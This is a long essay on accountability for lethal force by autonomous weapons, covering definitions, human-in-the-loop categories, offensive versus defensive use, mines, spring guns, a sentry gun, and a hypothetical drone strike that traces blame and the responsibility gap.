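# Accountability for lethal force by autonomous weapons in offensive and defensive use

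## Autonomous weapons, and what it means to answer for a killing

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can pick out a particular object or person and apply force to it without further action by a human operator. Some of these weapons are old and simple, such as land mines and systems that shoot down incoming missiles. Others are new and use artificial intelligence to recognise vehicles or people in a camera image. Much of the moral and legal argument about them concerns accountability, meaning whether an identifiable person or body must explain a killing and can be blamed, punished or required to compensate for it.

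Many warships carry a close-in weapon system, a radar-guided gun that destroys missiles shortly before they hit. The US Navy's version is the Phalanx. *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016) describes how crews use these guns. Normally an operator identifies each incoming missile or plane and fires at it. If too many arrive at once, the operator switches on an automatic mode, in which the computer targets and fires by itself, but a person can still stop it with an override switch. More than two dozen militaries have guns of this type, and they have used them for decades without opposition.

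A drone might be sent to search a district for soldiers. Horowitz imagined one that looks exactly like the American Reaper but carries software that lets it fly off after activation, look for a particular person or group, and fire missiles at them. He wrote in 2016 that no military appeared to be planning such a weapon. Ten years later, reports conflict on whether autonomous weapons have been used. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons in use in Ukraine and Gaza. Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* cites analysts who say that Russia has already used autonomous weapons in Ukraine, and the United States in Iran.

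Both weapons meet the definition, but they differ in most of the ways that matter morally. The gun fires at something already attacking the ship, usually over open water. The drone looks for people in streets where civilians live, and the people it finds may be doing nothing hostile at that moment. Soldiers call missiles, drones and vehicles materiel targets, as opposed to persons.

### One engagement, step by step

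An attack with any weapon has roughly six steps. A sensor or a person detects something, and a person or a program identifies it, for example as a missile, a tank or a rifleman. The next steps are selecting one object in view as the target, deciding whether to attack it now, and firing. The last step is assessing what the shot did and whether to fire again.

Software does the middle steps by comparison. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) relays an account from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, in which sensors register heat, movement, shape or speed, and the system compares these readings with a target profile defined in advance. "Decision" therefore overstates what happens inside the weapon, which only checks whether the readings match the profile.

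| Weapon | What people settle beforehand | What the weapon does by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Land mine | Where to lay it | Detects and explodes; whatever sets it off is the target |
| Close-in gun in automatic mode | When to switch it on | Every step from detection to firing |
| Missile interceptor, such as Israel's Iron Dome | Where to place it and when to switch it on | Every step from detection to firing, unless the crew intervenes |
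| Loitering munition, such as Israel's Harpy | Where to send it, and against which type of radar | Every step from detection to impact |
| Drone that homes in on a target its operator marked | The target | Steers the last stretch and hits |
| Drone that homes in on a target its software picked | The place | Identifies, selects and hits |

In a mine, pressure on the fuse takes the place of separate steps for identifying a target, selecting it and deciding to attack. An interceptor does much more. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, describes how Iron Dome's radar detects an object and the system then uses information such as the object's direction and speed to determine whether it is worth shooting at. A loitering munition is a missile that circles over an area until its sensor finds something to attack; the Harpy searches for emissions from a certain type of radar.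 Mines, loitering munitions and most small attack drones destroy themselves when they strike, so people have to assess the results afterwards, if anyone does.

Autonomous weapons differ from other weapons in that they select their own targets. Horowitz's example of a weapon that does not is the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that guides itself to the target by internal navigation and radar. The pilot has chosen the target, usually from radar data and far beyond visual range, so hardly anyone calls the missile autonomous. The same reasoning applies to a drone that loses its radio link and steers itself into the truck its operator marked.

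A small change in software is enough to move that drone across the line. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Outlook India's summary of an investigation by *The New York Times*, operators directed the drone towards the gas station and software then chose what to hit, probably propane tanks. The recovered wreckage included a small Nvidia computer and software that appeared to use visual recognition. This makes the account plausible, but it is an inference from parts, and nobody has published a record of the attack from the people who launched it. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person who launches such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

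Decision-support systems are programs that propose targets or actions and leave the attack to people. They can detect, identify and even rank targets, but they never fire, so they fall outside the definition even when their users depend on them heavily.

### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and lawyers often sort weapons by the human's role in an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop an attack. With a human out of the loop, no person can approve or stop an attack in time. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons with a human in the loop and "full autonomy" for those with a human out of it.

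These categories are not clear-cut. *Warfare* applies "semi-autonomous" to systems with a human *on* the loop, while other texts use the word for different weapons. The entry also describes a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving in a zone but that its commander can switch off. It treats the difference as one of degree and says that the Phalanx and Iron Dome may permit oversight too, though a person's ability to monitor and react is far poorer than the machine's. If nobody could reach the switch before the gun fired, nobody was on the loop in a sense that matters for accountability. A weapon can also change class within a minute, since the ship's gun has a human in the loop only until the operator turns on automatic mode.

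### Why states still disagree about the definition

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that international forums had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. That changed on September 4, when a group of government experts meeting in Geneva adopted its final report by consensus, as its chair confirms in a United Nations (2026) transcript. The group met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by its human operator.

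The chair explained the wording shortly before adoption, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The test is what a system is capable of doing. Some delegations proposed asking what it was designed for or what its primary function was, but the group did not adopt their proposals. Under the chair's distinction, a weapon is outside the characterisation if the people planning an attack have picked out the particular enemy formation it goes after, such as a specific column of tanks. It is inside if they have named only a class of targets, such as any tank in a valley, and the system determines which of them to attack.

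This characterisation does not fully settle what counts as an autonomous weapon. Turkey put on record in the same session that it regards the characterisation as descriptive and that it does not prejudge future understandings. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. States know that they may later have to regulate or give up whatever they call an autonomous weapon now.

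That is the main reason for the disagreement. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) sorts the existing definitions into a "standard" and a "demanding" view. The standard view is the one at the head of this section, and the Pentagon, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch all hold some version of it. It covers mines and missile interceptors that armies have owned for decades, and a new rule based on it would also bind the ship's gun. Demanding views add a condition, which can make the definition so narrow that a state can renounce a weapon nobody has. Britain's defence ministry used to require that the system be capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", so it could say that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. France, according to Gulf News, rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits what it calls partially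 autonomous ones.

Lundgren and Wood raise another good objection to demanding definitions, some of which require that a weapon can change its own internal rules while in use. International law obliges states to review new weapons before fielding them, and a weapon that might rewrite its program on the battlefield could hardly pass. Such a definition therefore makes every autonomous weapon illegal before any particular case is considered. They also think the September wording is too broad in one respect, because an interceptor that only targets missiles can still drop debris on a town, which makes it "capable of" causing loss of life. The standard view has the advantage of covering both the gun and the drone while leaving open whether either is permissible.

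### Three rules for any attack

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, covers autonomous weapons just as it covers rifles. Three of its rules apply to nearly every attack.

Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objects, and so to tell them from civilians and civilian objects. They also may not attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Georgia Haines, a Red Cross legal adviser quoted by WGCU, doubts that autonomous weapons can read the signals that separate a soldier who is still fighting from one who wants to surrender.

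Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Attackers may not go ahead if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. No sensor measures either quantity, so a person has to weigh them at some point, if only when setting the weapon's operating limits.

Precautions in attack are the feasible steps that spare civilians: checking that the target is what it seems to be, choosing the weapon and timing that endanger the fewest people, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different.

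Horowitz's remark about the Harpy shows that an attack can satisfy distinction and still violate proportionality or precautions. The munition will destroy its radar whether the radar stands on a military base or on the roof of a school. An enemy air-defence radar is a lawful target in both places, so the weapon may match signal to profile perfectly and satisfy distinction. The danger to children in the school falls under proportionality and precautions, and the target profile contains nothing about them. Whoever launches the Harpy has to make those judgements in advance, for a place they may not be able to see. A captain who switches on a gun far out at sea has much less to assess.

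### Four ways to answer for a killing

Suppose the searching drone kills a farmer who was carrying a length of pipe. People who ask who is accountable may want any of four things.

The farmer's family, the public or a military investigator can demand an explanation of why the drone was there, what its sensors registered and who judged the district suitable for it. Somebody can owe this explanation even if nobody did anything wrong. To give it, that person needs records and enough understanding of the system to interpret them.

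They may want to know whom to blame. Moral blame falls on a person who acted wrongly, knew or should have known better, and could have done otherwise. An officer who launched the drone after tests had shown it confusing tools with rifles could fairly be blamed. It's much less clear whether to blame an officer whose well-tested drone failed in a way no one foresaw, and Horowitz doubts that it would be fair to hold a commander accountable for a malfunction that was not the commander's fault.

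They may want a conviction, which requires a court, proof and usually a guilty mind (*mens rea*). A machine has no guilty mind, as *Warfare* notes, so prosecutors must look to the person who activated it or to a superior. Military law already makes commanders answer for some crimes of their subordinates, typically when they knew or should have known and did nothing. It is hard to prove that a commander knew or should have known about behaviour that nobody predicted.

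Or they may want compensation from the state, which requires the least from any individual. Horowitz mentions vicarious liability as a possible model. Under that rule, an employer pays for harm that an employee does at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. Similarly, under the law of war, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do and can owe compensation if it violates the rules. The farmer's family could receive money even if no officer was to blame.

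An army can satisfy some of these demands and fail others. Horowitz writes that no one was held personally accountable when a malfunctioning American Patriot missile battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003, and the Patriot wasn't even the sort of weapon that most people worry about. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when no human can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful harm. Their worry is about blame and punishment, and a state could pay compensation whether or not there is such a gap.

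### The two claims

Two ethical claims are at issue here. The first, called graded accountability here, is that the more offensive the use of a weapon, the more human accountability it requires. This implies that the drone over the district needs more accountability than the gun on the ship, but as stated it leaves open how much more, in which of the four senses, and what makes a use offensive.

The other claim is that any machine that takes human life must be controllable, reliable and overseen by people. Controllability is the degree to which people can limit, direct, stop and recall a weapon. Reliability is the probability that the weapon works as designed in the conditions in which soldiers use it. Human oversight means that a person with the information, time and authority to intervene supervises the weapon while it operates. Campaigners and many governments prefer the term "meaningful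 human control", a disputed standard that requires people to keep enough control over an attack to be responsible for it.

Unlike graded accountability, this claim makes no exception for defence. The ship's gun can fire at planes as well as missiles, and if a plane has a pilot, the gun has to meet all three requirements.

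## What counts as offensive use, and why it might require more accountability

Graded accountability requires ranking uses of a weapon by how offensive they are. This is harder than the contrast between the ship's gun and the searching drone suggests, because people use "offensive" in at least four senses, and a use that is offensive in one sense is often defensive in another.

### Four meanings of "offensive"

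"Offensive" can describe a war. An army fights an offensive war if its state is the aggressor, whatever its soldiers are doing on a given day. The United Nations Charter lets states use force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval, and prohibits nearly all other wars between states.

Officers usually use "offensive" to describe the operation. Troops on the offensive advance to take ground or destroy enemy forces, while troops on the defensive hold a position. In Normandy in 1944, the Allied soldiers who landed were on the offensive, though they were fighting an aggressor, and the German gunners above the beaches were on the defensive, though their own state had started the war.

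Others classify a use by its target, calling it offensive if the weapon is aimed at people and defensive if it is aimed at an incoming missile or shell.

Finally, "offensive" can describe how an engagement begins. A weapon may search for targets, or only respond to an attack already under way.

Many weapons are offensive in some of these senses and not in others. Israel's Trophy system, which armies mount on tanks, shoots down rockets just before they hit. If the tank is leading an assault, the operation is offensive, but Trophy targets a munition and responds to an attack. A minefield in front of a trench helps hold a position, but it kills people. The Harpy searches enemy territory, but it looks for radars. An interceptor drone patrolling above its own country's capital also searches, but only for other drones.

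Autonomous weapons that target objects can also kill people. In a chapter of *Responsible AI for Security Applications and in Armed Conflict* (Voeneky, Kellmeyer et al., 2022), the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus expects armies to build autonomous weapons mainly to attack objects that machines can easily identify, such as tanks, submarines and radar stations. But a tank has a crew, and a weapon designed to attack submarines might sink a boat full of refugees. He considers such unintended deaths a more serious problem for autonomous weapons than intended ones.

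Strikes against an attack that has not yet begun are especially hard to classify as offensive or defensive. In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground and said it was defending itself against an imminent attack. Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, finds no legal ground for excluding autonomous weapons from self-defence in advance, provided that people have programmed them properly and activate them in the right circumstances. She makes an exception for anticipatory strikes, because lawyers disagree about when such strikes are legal and the weapons' behaviour is hard to predict. She thinks this combination is likely to lead to a violation of international law.

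She also observes that whether a weapon's functions are defensive or offensive depends on the task. This is true in all four senses. An army can buy a weapon for defence and later use it offensively.

### Four arguments for graded accountability

The simplest argument starts from what the target is doing:

1. Soldiers may kill only people who are liable to attack, meaning people who have lost their right not to be attacked.
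2. A person who is attacking shows by his conduct that he is liable.
3. A person whom a weapon has searched for may have shown nothing of the kind, so somebody has to establish his liability from other evidence, and to answer for that judgement.
4. Therefore a weapon that searches for people requires more human accountability than one that answers attacks.

This argument works only if "offensive" use means that the weapon searches for people. Who is advancing doesn't matter, since a soldier in an assault and a soldier in a trench can both be shooting.

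Leveringhaus distinguishes two traditions in the ethics of killing. In one, permission to kill depends on the killer's intentions. In the other, it depends on whether the target is liable. He points out that if only the target's liability matters, someone may be allowed to kill a liable person even though nobody could hold the killer responsible. This would seem to make accountability unnecessary. But a judgment that the target is liable can be wrong, and somebody should answer for the evidence behind it, so the argument for accountability still holds if we read it as a claim about evidence.

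Read that way, the argument has exceptions in both directions. Conduct can mislead, as when air-defence crews have mistaken airliners for attackers. And some targets that are not attacking are easy to identify, such as a column of tanks with enemy markings. The argument therefore supports more accountability wherever the evidence is poor. The evidence is often poor when a weapon searches for individuals among civilians, the use that worries people most.

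A second argument excuses the defender:

1. People can be at fault for not deliberating only if they had time to deliberate.
2. A crew under missile attack has seconds.
3. Therefore it is unfair to require the crew to judge every engagement, or to blame them for not doing so.

Here "defensive" has to mean responding to an attack under way. Holding a position is not enough, because soldiers who lay a minefield may have weeks to think about it. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post argues that defensive weapons raise the same problem of responsibility as offensive ones, because if an enemy fires hundreds of missiles at once, nobody has time to really approve each interception, so the system makes the decision.

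The two positions are compatible. The lack of time reduces only the crew's blame, and it does not change the duty to explain or the duty to compensate. Other people had months or years to decide what the system would treat as a threat, where it would be placed and when a crew could switch it to automatic. Kleczkowska locates the decisive human choices in these earlier stages because nobody can intervene in a fully autonomous weapon after activation. Deliberation is therefore still as necessary under time pressure, but other people have to do it beforehand.

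A third argument puts a burden on the attacker:

1. Whoever chooses the time and place of a fight can check the facts first, or decide not to fight.
2. The side that attacks usually makes that choice.
3. Therefore an attacker who has not checked has chosen not to check, and deserves more blame for a mistake than a defender who could not.

This reason depends on the operation, because it concerns which side has the initiative. It is the strongest of the four for assigning blame, but it does not apply to every attack. A mobile missile launcher may drive off within minutes of firing, so the side trying to destroy it has little more time to act than an air-defence crew has.

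Autonomy complicates the argument further, because an officer who sends out a weapon to hunt tanks chooses the area and the hour of launch but not the tank. He gives up part of the choice that made him more accountable than a defender. Leveringhaus does not accept this as an excuse, because the people who launch such a weapon knowingly expose everyone in the area to the risk that it may behave in unforeseen ways.

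The remaining argument is about place:

1. People can foresee what a weapon will hit only if they know what may come within its reach.
2. A defended area has known boundaries, and its defenders can fence it, clear it and warn people away.
3. A weapon sent into enemy territory meets whatever happens to be there.
4. Therefore weapons sent out require more accountability than weapons that guard an area.

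This argument works well for a gun on a ship in open water, but less well for a missile battery beside a city, whose range may include an airport's approach routes. It can also favour an attack, because a strike on a group of warships in mid-ocean endangers fewer bystanders than the defence of a harbour. The argument depends on how well people know the surroundings, and whether a use is offensive is only a rough guide to that.

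Leveringhaus makes another relevant argument, although he does not apply it to offence and defence. Human soldiers can decline, out of pity or mercy, to kill people they are allowed to kill, whereas a weapon that nobody can recall will carry out its program. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) collects such cases, including George Orwell's account of not shooting at a Fascist soldier in Spain who was running along a trench, holding up his trousers. Soldiers have much more room for mercy towards people who are asleep, washing or running away than towards a pilot about to bomb a town, where there is little, or a missile, where there is none. Leveringhaus accepts that saving many lives could outweigh the loss of this mercy, so the argument raises the justification required for a searching weapon without ruling the weapon out.

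### Whether the justice of the war matters

None of these arguments uses "offensive" to mean fighting an aggressive war, the sense that carries the most moral weight in ordinary speech. Philosophers disagree about whether a war's being aggressive should make a difference to soldiers.

Walzer judges the decision to fight a war separately from how soldiers conduct it. He blames political leaders for aggression, but holds that soldiers on both sides have the same right to kill enemy soldiers and the same duty to spare civilians. On this view, an invading ship's crew may defend it with an automatic gun on the same terms as any other crew.

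Jeff McMahan rejects this equality in *Killing in War* (2009). He holds that people become liable to attack by being responsible for an unjust threat, and a soldier who resists an invasion poses no unjust threat. An invader who kills such a soldier therefore wrongs him, even in a fair fight. McMahan compares the invader to a bank robber, who does not gain a right of self-defence when a guard draws a gun. He accepts that many soldiers on the unjust side have excuses, such as ignorance or coercion.

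McMahan's view weakens the argument from conduct. A soldier's shooting shows that he is dangerous, but not whether his cause is just. If McMahan is right, an aggressor's air-defence gun that kills a defending air force's pilot kills someone who was not liable to be killed, even though the gun fired only in response to an attack.

Even so, the justice of the war is a poor basis for deciding how much accountability a weapon requires. It is the same for every weapon an army uses in a war, so it cannot explain why the army's drone should require more accountability than its gun. It is also the point on which the two sides are least likely to agree, since nearly every government at war claims to be defending itself. McMahan himself accepts that the law of war should, for practical reasons, treat both sides alike. The law already does this. The preamble to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement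 to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to apply its protections whatever the causes of the conflict.

Roff (2015), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus ad Bellum Proportionality*, argues that a state should not go to war with autonomous weapons even in the clearest case of defence against an unjust aggressor. *Jus ad bellum* is the part of just war theory that concerns the decision to fight, and its proportionality rule compares the harm of the whole war with the good it can achieve. According to *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, objections based on proportionality and last resort rest on the claim that these weapons lead to more wars, either by making war cheaper or by serving as propaganda. The article replies that critics overlook how hard it is to calculate a war's proportionality and confuse proportionate effects with precise weapons. Roff's conclusion is extreme,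 since it would require an invaded country with no other weapons to surrender rather than use these. But it is a useful reminder that a just cause does not settle which means are permissible.

### The legal definition of an attack

Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I poses a more direct difficulty because it defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". Under this definition, a gunner who shoots down a bomber over his own city carries out an attack, and he must follow the same rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions as the bomber's crew. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but most states have.

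A supporter of graded accountability can reply that the law sets a minimum, and that ethics may require more from some people. That is fair, but it shows only that grading is compatible with the law. A better reply comes from the rule on precautions, Article 57 of the same treaty, which requires only what is feasible given the time and information available. A crew with ten seconds can do less than a staff with two days, so the rule requires more checking from the staff. The law therefore does contain a kind of grading, but it is based on circumstances rather than on whether the use is offensive, so less checking is required of an attacker in a hurry than of a defender with plenty of time.

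### Mines

Anti-personnel mines are about as defensive as a weapon can be in the military sense, because they stay where soldiers put them and most armies lay them to protect positions and borders. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty still prohibits them, and more than 160 states had joined it by 2025.

The treaty's definition covers mines that are set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. It excludes mines designed to be set off by vehicles, as well as munitions that a soldier detonates by remote control after seeing who is there. The drafters thus objected to weapons that target people without a human decision at the moment of the explosion, whether an army used them to attack or to defend.

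One reply is that mines are a special case, because they remain deadly long after a war and cannot tell a soldier from a child. A defensive weapon that could be switched off and could recognise its targets might deserve more lenient treatment. Leveringhaus doubts that autonomous weapons would stop being dangerous when a war ended. He asks how an operator could then regain control of an autonomous submarine somewhere on the high seas, and notes that it could stay much readier for combat than an old mine.

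Another reply is that some states have left the treaty because they fear invasion. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal, citing the threat from Russia, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine, already at war, declared that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. These governments evidently believe that defence can justify a weapon they had renounced. Their decisions are good evidence of how much military value they see in mines, but not of whether the original moral judgement was mistaken.

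The five states that left also remain bound by the mines protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It permits long-lasting anti-personnel mines only inside a marked area that soldiers monitor, with a fence or other barrier to keep civilians out. This rule puts the argument from place into law, since it lets a defender use the weapon only while he controls the surroundings.

### Spring guns and a sentry gun

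Civilian courts dealt with automatic defensive weapons long before computers existed. One was the spring gun, a firearm that goes off when an intruder pulls a wire or opens a door.

In *Bird v Holbrook*, an English case from 1828, a tulip grower had set a spring gun in his walled garden after thefts. He deliberately put up no warning because he wanted to catch the thief. The gun wounded a nineteen-year-old who had climbed in to fetch a stray peahen, and the court found the grower liable. In *Katko v Briney* (1971), the owners of an empty Iowa farmhouse had wired a shotgun to a bedroom door after a series of break-ins. It badly injured the leg of a man who had come to steal old bottles and jars. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld an award of $30,000 against the owners, even though the man was a thief.

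The Iowa court relied on the principle that an owner may not do through a device what he could not lawfully do in person. The owners could not lawfully have shot a man for taking jars if they had been standing in the bedroom, so they could not set a gun to shoot him in their absence. Under this principle, whether a device is permissible depends on what the person who sets it is permitted to do.

In war, unlike in a burglary, a sentry may shoot an enemy soldier walking towards his trench, so on this principle a device that shot only enemy soldiers would be permissible too. But the sentry may not shoot a soldier who is surrendering, or a child who has wandered past the fence. A device that cannot recognise these people might shoot them, which the sentry could not lawfully do. The cases also suggest that the justification for a weapon depends on what it defends. An English statute of 1827 banned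 spring guns but allowed them inside a house at night, when they might protect the people asleep there. The ship's gun protects a crew, so it is much easier to justify than a spring gun protecting a tulip bed.

South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun illustrates these issues. Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed it for the Demilitarized Zone, the strip about 250 kilometres long between the two Koreas. It combines cameras, a laser rangefinder and a machine gun, and it treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy. It asks the person for a spoken password. If the answer is wrong or slow, it can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use the machine gun, though an operator can override it.

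Observers disagree about whether the SGR-A1 can fire without an operator's approval. According to a 2008 study at California Polytechnic State University, it has a fully automatic mode, but a company spokesman said in 2010 that the robots could not automatically fire at people they detected. Outsiders cannot verify either claim because South Korea classifies the project as highly secret. If the spokesman was right, the SGR-A1 has a human in the loop and is not an autonomous weapon.

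If the gun does have the automatic mode, South Korea would be using it to hold a border against a hostile neighbour. That use is defensive in two senses, but the targets are people. The argument from place supports the gun, because the zone has clear boundaries and civilians know to stay out, but the argument from conduct supports it only weakly, because a person on foot in the zone may not be attacking anyone. In 2012, for example, a North Korean soldier who would not have known a password crossed the zone to defect and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks.

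Lack of time is a very weak reason to let the gun fire without a human decision. Its sensors reportedly detect a person about two kilometres away at night, and someone walking at five kilometres an hour would take 24 minutes to cover that distance. Hills and trees would shorten the warning, and a large assault might overwhelm the operators. But in the ordinary case of one person approaching at night, an operator has plenty of time to look at the screen and decide whether to fire.

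### Grading by force and by circumstances

Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence*, propose a different scale. Two of the four authors worked at a British defence ministry laboratory, and the ministry sponsored the research. They sort military uses of AI by purpose rather than by what a system was designed to do, because users can easily turn digital technology to new ends. Their three classes are:

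- Sustainment and support, such as logistics and the protection of networks. These uses have to be transparent and respect human autonomy, including people's ability to contest and override the system's decisions.
- Adversarial and non-kinetic uses, such as cyber operations against an enemy. These also need meaningful human control and measures against escalation. Attackers have to distinguish legitimate targets, respond proportionately and provide redress for mistakes.
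- Adversarial and kinetic uses, from software that helps soldiers to identify targets to autonomous weapons. These inherit all the earlier requirements. The weapon must also be able to tell combatants from civilians and recognise surrender, and its use must respect the enemy's dignity.

Although the scheme is graded, Taddeo and colleagues state that a system must meet the same requirements in offensive and defensive use, and that both uses must be accountable and proportionate. The ship's gun and the searching drone therefore belong to the same class. Taddeo and colleagues also say that the ethical problems vary with a weapon's autonomy, the force it can apply and whether its targets are objects or people, so there is room for differences within the class.

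They did not work out those differences. Their article gives detailed principles only for the first two classes and leaves kinetic uses to later work. But their principle of human control for cyber operations is already demanding, since it requires at a minimum that someone on the loop understand the system and be able to switch it off in time. This excludes fire-and-forget weapons. Kinetic uses must also meet this requirement, so a loitering munition that nobody can recall would fail it, as would the ship's gun if the attack came too fast for anyone to reach the switch.

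Amoroso and Tamburrini come closer to graded accountability. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they say people should keep three roles. A person has to be able to stop a malfunction before it harms civilians, somebody has to be in a position to bear legal responsibility, and a moral agent rather than a machine has to make the decisions that affect people's lives. Their book chapter, *Autonomy in weapons systems and its meaningful human control* (2021), explains that the control required depends on the weapon's mission, where it is used and how it performs its tasks.

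One of their rules covers weapons with an exclusively defensive function against materiel, in a sufficiently structured setting. These weapons need only a human on the loop, meaning that operators supervise target selection and can override it. The rule combines several senses of "offensive" with the argument from place, and a weapon must meet all the conditions to qualify. The SGR-A1 would not qualify because it targets people.

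Amoroso and Tamburrini apply stricter control to everything else by default, because nobody can be certain how these weapons will behave. They allow exceptions only by international agreement, which would stop a government from relaxing control simply by calling its own use defensive. But a state with a safe defensive system would have to wait for other states, including its enemies, to agree.

### One drone, four targets

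Suppose that a country under invasion has a small, fast interceptor drone, which rams whatever matches its target profile. The operators can change the profile and the permitted area between flights. They use the drone in four ways, with invented but plausible times:

| Target | Operation | People targeted? | Attack under way? | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile heading for a power station | Holding | No | Yes | About a minute |
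| Crewed bomber approaching a city | Holding | Yes | Yes | Several minutes |
| Launch crew behind the enemy's lines, after firing | Striking out | Yes | Between salvos | Minutes, before they drive away |
| Column retreating towards the border | Pursuing | Yes | No | Hours |

The missile is the easiest case because nobody is on board, so the question of liability does not arise, and letting it through may kill people. The crew can reasonably let the drone act by itself once they have set it up, though somebody must still be accountable for where the debris falls.

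The bomber case differs for the defender only in that people will die. The attack is under way, and the drone stays in the defender's airspace. But the approaching plane could be an airliner or one of the defender's own aircraft, and the operators have a few minutes to check its radio signals and flight path, so the argument from time does not excuse them from making those checks.

The arguments conflict in the case of the launch crew. They have just fired missiles at a city and may soon do so again, so there is strong evidence that they are liable to attack, if the drone finds the right people. Time is short, as in defence. But the operators are sending the drone into territory they do not control, perhaps into a village where other trucks look much like the launcher. A person who confirms the launcher on a video link could remove most of this danger. If the enemy jams the link, the operators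 have to decide whether stopping the next salvo is worth the risk to the village.

All the arguments for more accountability apply to an attack on the retreating column. The soldiers are still lawful targets, since retreat is not surrender, but some may be trying to surrender, and the column may be carrying prisoners or civilians. The operators have hours to check. They could also decide to let the column go, which a drone cannot decide for them once it has picked its target.

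If the invader's army used the same drone in the same four ways, nothing in the table would change. Walzer would judge its operators by the same rules as the defender's. But McMahan would say that the invader's operators wrong the soldiers they kill in the last three cases, however carefully they check their targets.

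## Who answers when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly

Suppose again that the searching drone has killed a farmer carrying a length of pipe. Who should answer for his death depends on what the people behind the drone knew and could have done, so the case needs more facts. The ones that follow are invented.

Near dusk, an army under mortar fire from a farming district sends a drone to find the mortar crews. Enemy jamming cuts the radio link soon after launch, as the army expected. Twenty minutes later, the software matches a farmer carrying a pipe to its profile of a man carrying a mortar barrel, and the drone dives at him and explodes.

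### Tracing the strike back

The operator is a sergeant who set the search area and launched the drone. She knew what it was searching for, and that she could not call it back once the link was lost. Her instructors had told her that the software could tell weapons from tools, so she could not have foreseen this mistake. She could have prevented it only by refusing an order that looked lawful. An inquiry might still blame her, as others have blamed operators for failures they could not have prevented.

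Her commander, a major, chose the district, the hour and the weapon. He knew from patrol reports that farmers there work until dark. He could foresee that the drone would fly over civilians, but not that it would misidentify a pipe as a mortar. He could have waited an hour until the fields were empty, but the mortar fire would have continued in the meantime.

The defence ministry official who approved the drone knew the most. She had read a test report in which the software mistook a pipe or pole for a mortar barrel in 3 of 200 trials. She approved the drone on condition that nobody use it over inhabited farmland, but she put the condition on page 40, and the one-page summary she signed for field units left it out. She could foresee this kind of death, and adding one sentence to the summary would probably have prevented it.

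The tester found the error and reported it accurately. He had tested the drone on a desert range, using only pipes he brought himself, so he could not estimate how often the drone would encounter pipes in a farming district. He could have asked for trials on a farm. Other people were responsible for deciding whether 3 errors in 200 were acceptable.

The designers, at a private company, had trained the software on thousands of pictures of weapons and very few of farm tools. They knew it would make some mistakes and told the ministry so. They could have collected more pictures, but they had met the error limit in their contract and nobody had mentioned farms.

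The state's officials together knew everything that mattered. The state bought the drone and ran a system in which a summary could omit a safety condition. It could have prevented the death by fixing the system or not fielding the drone.

The official deserves most of the blame for this death, and the major perhaps deserves some. The family faces a practical difficulty because they will probably never see page 40.

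In a second version of the case, the testers did run trials on farms, the software made no errors, and there was no condition to omit. But the drones keep learning during the campaign, with the software updating after each strike. The mortar crews in this district happen to drive white pickups, and within a week the software classifies a man unloading a long object from a white pickup as a member of a crew. Nobody wrote or noticed this rule. The farmer also drives a white pickup. This section calls this case the truck error and the earlier one the pipe error.

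### The argument that nobody is responsible

The truck error is an example of a responsibility gap. The term comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), who wrote mostly about civilian machines such as elevators, a Mars rover and a robot dog. His argument has five steps:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
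2. The operator controls an ordinary machine as long as it behaves as the manual specifies. If it does not, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A machine that learns during use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict everything it will do.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, neither of them has enough control.
5. Therefore nobody can justly bear responsibility for those actions.

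In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the elevator was not defective in the usual sense. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

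Armies can avoid part of this problem by freezing the software before they deploy it, and the legal review of new weapons gives them good reason to. Frozen software is still opaque because, as Matthias explains, people can find out what a neural network has learned only by giving it test cases and watching its output. But the testers at least examine the same program that the army will deploy.

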